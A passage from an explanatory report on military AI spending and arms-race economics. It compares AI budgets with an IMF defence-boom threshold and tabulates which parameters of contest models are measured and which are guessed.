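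Military AI spending is still small compared with the IMF's threshold for a defence spending boom. That threshold is an increase of 1% of GDP, or about $310 billion for the United States. The Pentagon's entire AI request is less than a fifth of that, so it could not produce a boom on its own. The full budget increase requested for 2027, at 1.4% of GDP, could produce one if Congress approved it and the higher spending lasted. The private AI infrastructure spending that Bego reports for 2025 is already about 1% of American GDP, which the IMF would count as a boom if it were an increase in a military budget.

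### Which numbers in the models are real?

Economists have measured or estimated some of the quantities in the models, but few of those that describe the effects of AI:

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Defence burden | Measured for most countries, estimated for China and Russia |
| AI's share of military spending | 0.9–9.2% of the American request, unknown for China |
| Decisiveness | About 0.5, inferred by Alekseev and Lin from the Cold War and its aftermath |
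| Reaction coefficient | No stable estimate |
| Value of the prize | 0.36 to 2.5 times American GDP, if the United States chose its budget optimally |
| Elasticity between soldiers and equipment | 1.15 to 1.98, from two models fitted to past data |
| Elasticity between AI and military judgment | Guess |
| Effect of AI on military effectiveness | Guess |
| Effect of AI on decisiveness | Guess |
| Share of output a conqueror could seize | Guess |
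| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Expert opinion, which varies widely |

Alekseev and Lin worked out the value of the prize from what the United States spent, so a match between the ratio contest's prediction and American spending is not a test of the model. With a decisiveness of 0.5 and a prize of 0.36 times American GDP, the ratio contest predicts that each of two equal rivals will spend 4.5% of American GDP on arms, which is fairly close to the actual American figure of 3.1%. With Alekseev and Lin's larger value for the prize, which comes from a version in which states keep their weapons for years, the same simple formula predicts 31%.
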